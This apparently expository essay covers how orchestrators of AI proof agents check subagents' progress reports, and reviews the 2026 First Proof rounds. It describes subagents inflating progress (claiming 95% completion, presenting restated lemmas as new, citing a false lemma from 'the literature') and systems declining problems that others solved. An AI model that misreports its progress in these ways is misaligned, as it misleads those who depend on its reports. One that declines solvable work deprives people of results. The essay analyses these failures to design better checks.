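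A program can also keep the list of open steps, so that no agent has to report it. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) presents Aria, which took about 16 days to prove 4,257 lemmas about Iris, a framework for verifying concurrent programs. When the proof checker rejects an attempt, the next agent gets the error message and the goal still open, so it doesn't need the previous agent's opinion of how close the attempt was.

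Counting closed steps is reasonable for a library of lemmas that people have already proved, but it can be badly misleading for a conjecture. F could split its reduction into twenty easy lemmas and the hard one, prove the twenty, and report that the proof is 95% complete. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agents did something similar when they moved all the difficulty into one helper lemma.

A dependency graph records which claims rest on which. *Designing an Agentic Tool for AI-Assisted Mathematical Proofs* (Wolz, 2026) proposes a "claim ledger" in which every nontrivial claim must link to its evidence, and a missing lemma or a circular argument prevents the system from finishing. A program can find a loop if the same statement appears twice, but it would miss the loop that F and G made if it treated their reworded statements as different lemmas. The orchestrator should therefore have an agent compare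 each new lemma with the earlier ones.

A registry of blocked approaches keeps new agents from repeating old failures. *What Mathematicians Teach Us About Balancing Openness and Rigor in AI Harnesses* describes Chao Xu's protocol, in which a blocked route gets no more budget until another branch produces a new mechanism, construction or piece of evidence. A subagent can get around this by calling a small variation a new mechanism. Calling a route blocked can also be an overclaim, if one agent only got stuck for an hour. The registry entry should include either the proof of equivalence or a list of what the agent tried.

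The last format is a stated level of confidence. Wolz would compute it from checks, such as whether the formalisation succeeded and whether the reviewers still have objections, rather than by asking the agent how sure it is. The weights would come from problems with known outcomes, and the system would cap scores at 0.9 until someone has compared them with results. This is sensible, but a score is useful only if everyone knows which claim it refers to. Most number theorists would be very confident that F's lemma is true, but that confidence doesn't measure F's chances of proving it.

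| Format | What a program can check | What a subagent can still inflate |
|---|---|---|
| Proof skeleton | Whether the open steps are enough to prove the theorem | How easy those steps are |
| Dependency graph | Which results rely on an open step | A restatement presented as a new lemma |
| Registry of blocked routes | Whether someone has recorded the route | How new a route is, or how thoroughly anyone tried it |
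| Confidence | How often past estimates were right | What the estimate is about |

### First Proof in February 2026

Knowing when to claim success is a similar problem, and *First Proof* (2026) gave AI companies a public test of it with ten research questions, mostly lemmas from mathematicians' own unpublished work. The organisers encrypted the answers, released the questions on February 5 and set a deadline of February 13. They didn't grade the results, so each company had to decide which of its proofs to believe.

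OpenAI published attempts at all ten First Proof problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), posted six days later, gave at least five of them (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) a high chance of being correct and described several others as still under review. OpenAI had at first believed its proof for problem 2 too, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. Its staff had sometimes suggested strategies to retry and, for some problems, had picked the best of several attempts, so the misplaced confidence reflected the company's judgment and not just a model's output.

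Google DeepMind's Aletheia, whose Verifier has to approve a solution before the system returns it, could decline to answer. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions with different base models and no human help. Neither version produced a solution to problems 1, 3, 4 or 6. They either reported "No solution found" or ran out of time. Experts judged the rest:

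| Problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |

Feng and colleagues count six problems solved out of six answered by taking the better of two solutions to each, one from each version of Aletheia (A and B). They acknowledge using their own expertise to choose. An orchestrator with only one version would have received four correct answers out of six from A or five from B. Three of the twelve solutions were wrong or inadequate, even though Aletheia could have withheld them.

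Version A's proof for problem 7 assumed that if a symmetry of order 2 moves every point of a space, the space's Euler characteristic (a number that describes its shape) must be even. That holds for spaces that are finite in a suitable sense, but the proof didn't show that this one was. In a further review, an AI called the solution fixable, rewrote it and passed it. Sun found that GPT-5.4 also has trouble disproving this step, because counterexamples are hard to find online and the model hasn't learned any.

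The experts also had trouble judging the solutions. Three specialists had approved version B's solution to problem 8 before the deadline, but a mathematician at Google had doubts, so Feng and colleagues collected more opinions. Five of the seven experts called the solution correct and two called it incomplete. None had found an error, but they disagreed about whether a sketchy step, which smooths a surface along its edges, would need only minor revisions. Three experts quickly accepted version A's solution to problem 8, but it was downgraded to inadequate after a closer look. Version B's solution to problem 7, which the team had guessed was wrong, turned out to be right.

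Aletheia declined to answer problems 4 and 6, which OpenAI's model probably solved, so declining a problem didn't mean that it was out of reach for AI. But declining also left experts with six problems to check instead of ten. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer answers if they were more reliable. The February results can't show whether the gain in reliability outweighs the lost answers, because the two companies used different models, experts and amounts of human help.

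### The later rounds

For the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) ran four systems themselves on ten new problems and had about 30 experts referee the answers. They received 39 of a possible 40 solutions, and a technical fault caused the missing one, so it seems no system declined a problem. OpenAI's prompt told its model not to return until it had a complete proof, much like the prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture.

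Seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one system. The referees often found that a solution covered the routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest step, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". One answer to problem 2, about a kind of Möbius band, relied on a published theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved and didn't apply to this kind of band. The system described its solution as only partial, and the referees rejected it.

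Problem 3 shows how a partial result can be worth having. Several independent events each have probability p and are given weights that add up to 1. The total weight of the events that happen is p on average. The problem is to find the values of p for which this total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights.

The ProofCouncil system found counterexamples to the inequality for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. Three equal weights give a counterexample for every p between 1/3 and 1/2. At p = 0.4, at least two of the three events must happen, and the chance of that is only 35.2%. The system also proved the inequality for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for a family of fractions 2/k that seems to be new. It didn't settle the remaining values below 1/3, but all three referees recommended only minor revisions. Another system's answer also included some correct cases, but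 its main argument used a false lemma that the system attributed to the literature, and the referees rejected the answer.

The human solution was also partial. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov showed that the inequality would follow from a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years, and used a known weaker version of that conjecture to prove the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect that proving it for p up to 1/3 may be about as hard as proving the conjecture. A strict rule against lemmas as strong as the theorem could have ruled out this approach before it produced anything.

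When referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones, Abouzaid and colleagues told them to call a gap minor only if they were so confident an expert could fix it that they wouldn't need to see the correction. An orchestrator could ask its checkers to apply the same test whenever a subagent calls a step routine.

Other definitions give different results. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), the grading policy for olympiad solutions treats a missing nontrivial argument as a substantial fault. The policy for First Proof treats it as minor if the solution states the claim and gives a coherent route to it, unless the grader has verified a reason why the route fails. F might pass under the First Proof policy if it included a plausible sketch of its counting argument. *PACE* (2026) fixes a scale from 0 to 7 for each problem, including what counts as partial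 progress, before anyone sees the proofs, which guards against adjusting the standard to suit the answer. An orchestrator could set such a scale when it writes the assignment.

The third round, in October 2026, was the first to penalise wrong answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and that a system that declined got zero. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −c, a system with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − c(1 − p), so it should answer only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). Guessing carries no penalty when c is 0, but when c is 1 the system should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. If a false lemma does an orchestrator nine times as much harm as a true one does good, the orchestrator should ask subagents to report a lemma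 only when they are more than 90% confident in it.

First Proof (2026) reports that, out of ten problems, ProofCouncil solved nine, GPT-6 Astra seven and an open-weight system none. Another academic system, MerLean, solved four, and Anthropic's Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three. Siege declined five problems, each of which some other system solved, and got three of the other five right (60%). GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and got 70% right, so Siege was no more reliable on the problems it answered, even though it declined half. This is weak evidence against declining, because there were only ten problems and the systems used different base models, but it shows that a system can decline often without being good at judging when it is right.

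The scoring also failed to reward partial progress. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that an acknowledged partial result scored zero for correctness, the same as a blank page, so a system wasn't penalized for reporting one honestly.

### What strictness costs

An all-or-nothing rule can discard a lot of partial progress. On the research-level problems of *IMProofBench* (2025), GPT-5.4 produced complete solutions in 49% of cases, partial progress in 42%, and no progress in 9%. Such a rule would also discard the special cases in OpenAI's October release. On Adamczewski and Bloom's hard Erdős problems, where only a complete Lean proof counted, four of the five models scored zero, so the scores can't show which of the four came closest.

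Judging partial progress risks overstating it. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) scores both complete solutions and useful advances on 82 open problems, with four reviews of each submission. Its reviewers credited GPT-6 Astra with solving 14% of the problems on average, but the benchmark has no reference answers to check whether they were too lenient.

Much partial progress doesn't need that kind of judgement because it can be stated as a theorem, such as "the inequality holds for p = 1/k" or "this lemma implies the conjecture". An orchestrator can check either one as strictly as a finished proof. Nobody can certify that a route is nearly finished, and people who would refuse partial reports are right to distrust that claim. F could have reported that it had proved the conjecture equivalent to a statement about three formulas, and that it had no method for proving the statement. The orchestrator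 could then have safely stored that result and sent its agents elsewhere.

The orchestrator shouldn't send all its agents to the routes with the most proved lemmas. Ribet's reduction of Fermat's Last Theorem to the modularity conjecture left a harder problem than the one it started from, and a team that rewarded only completed steps would have ranked it last. Reserving a small, fixed share of agents for routes with a new idea but no results yet would limit both wasted work and the chance of missing such a route.
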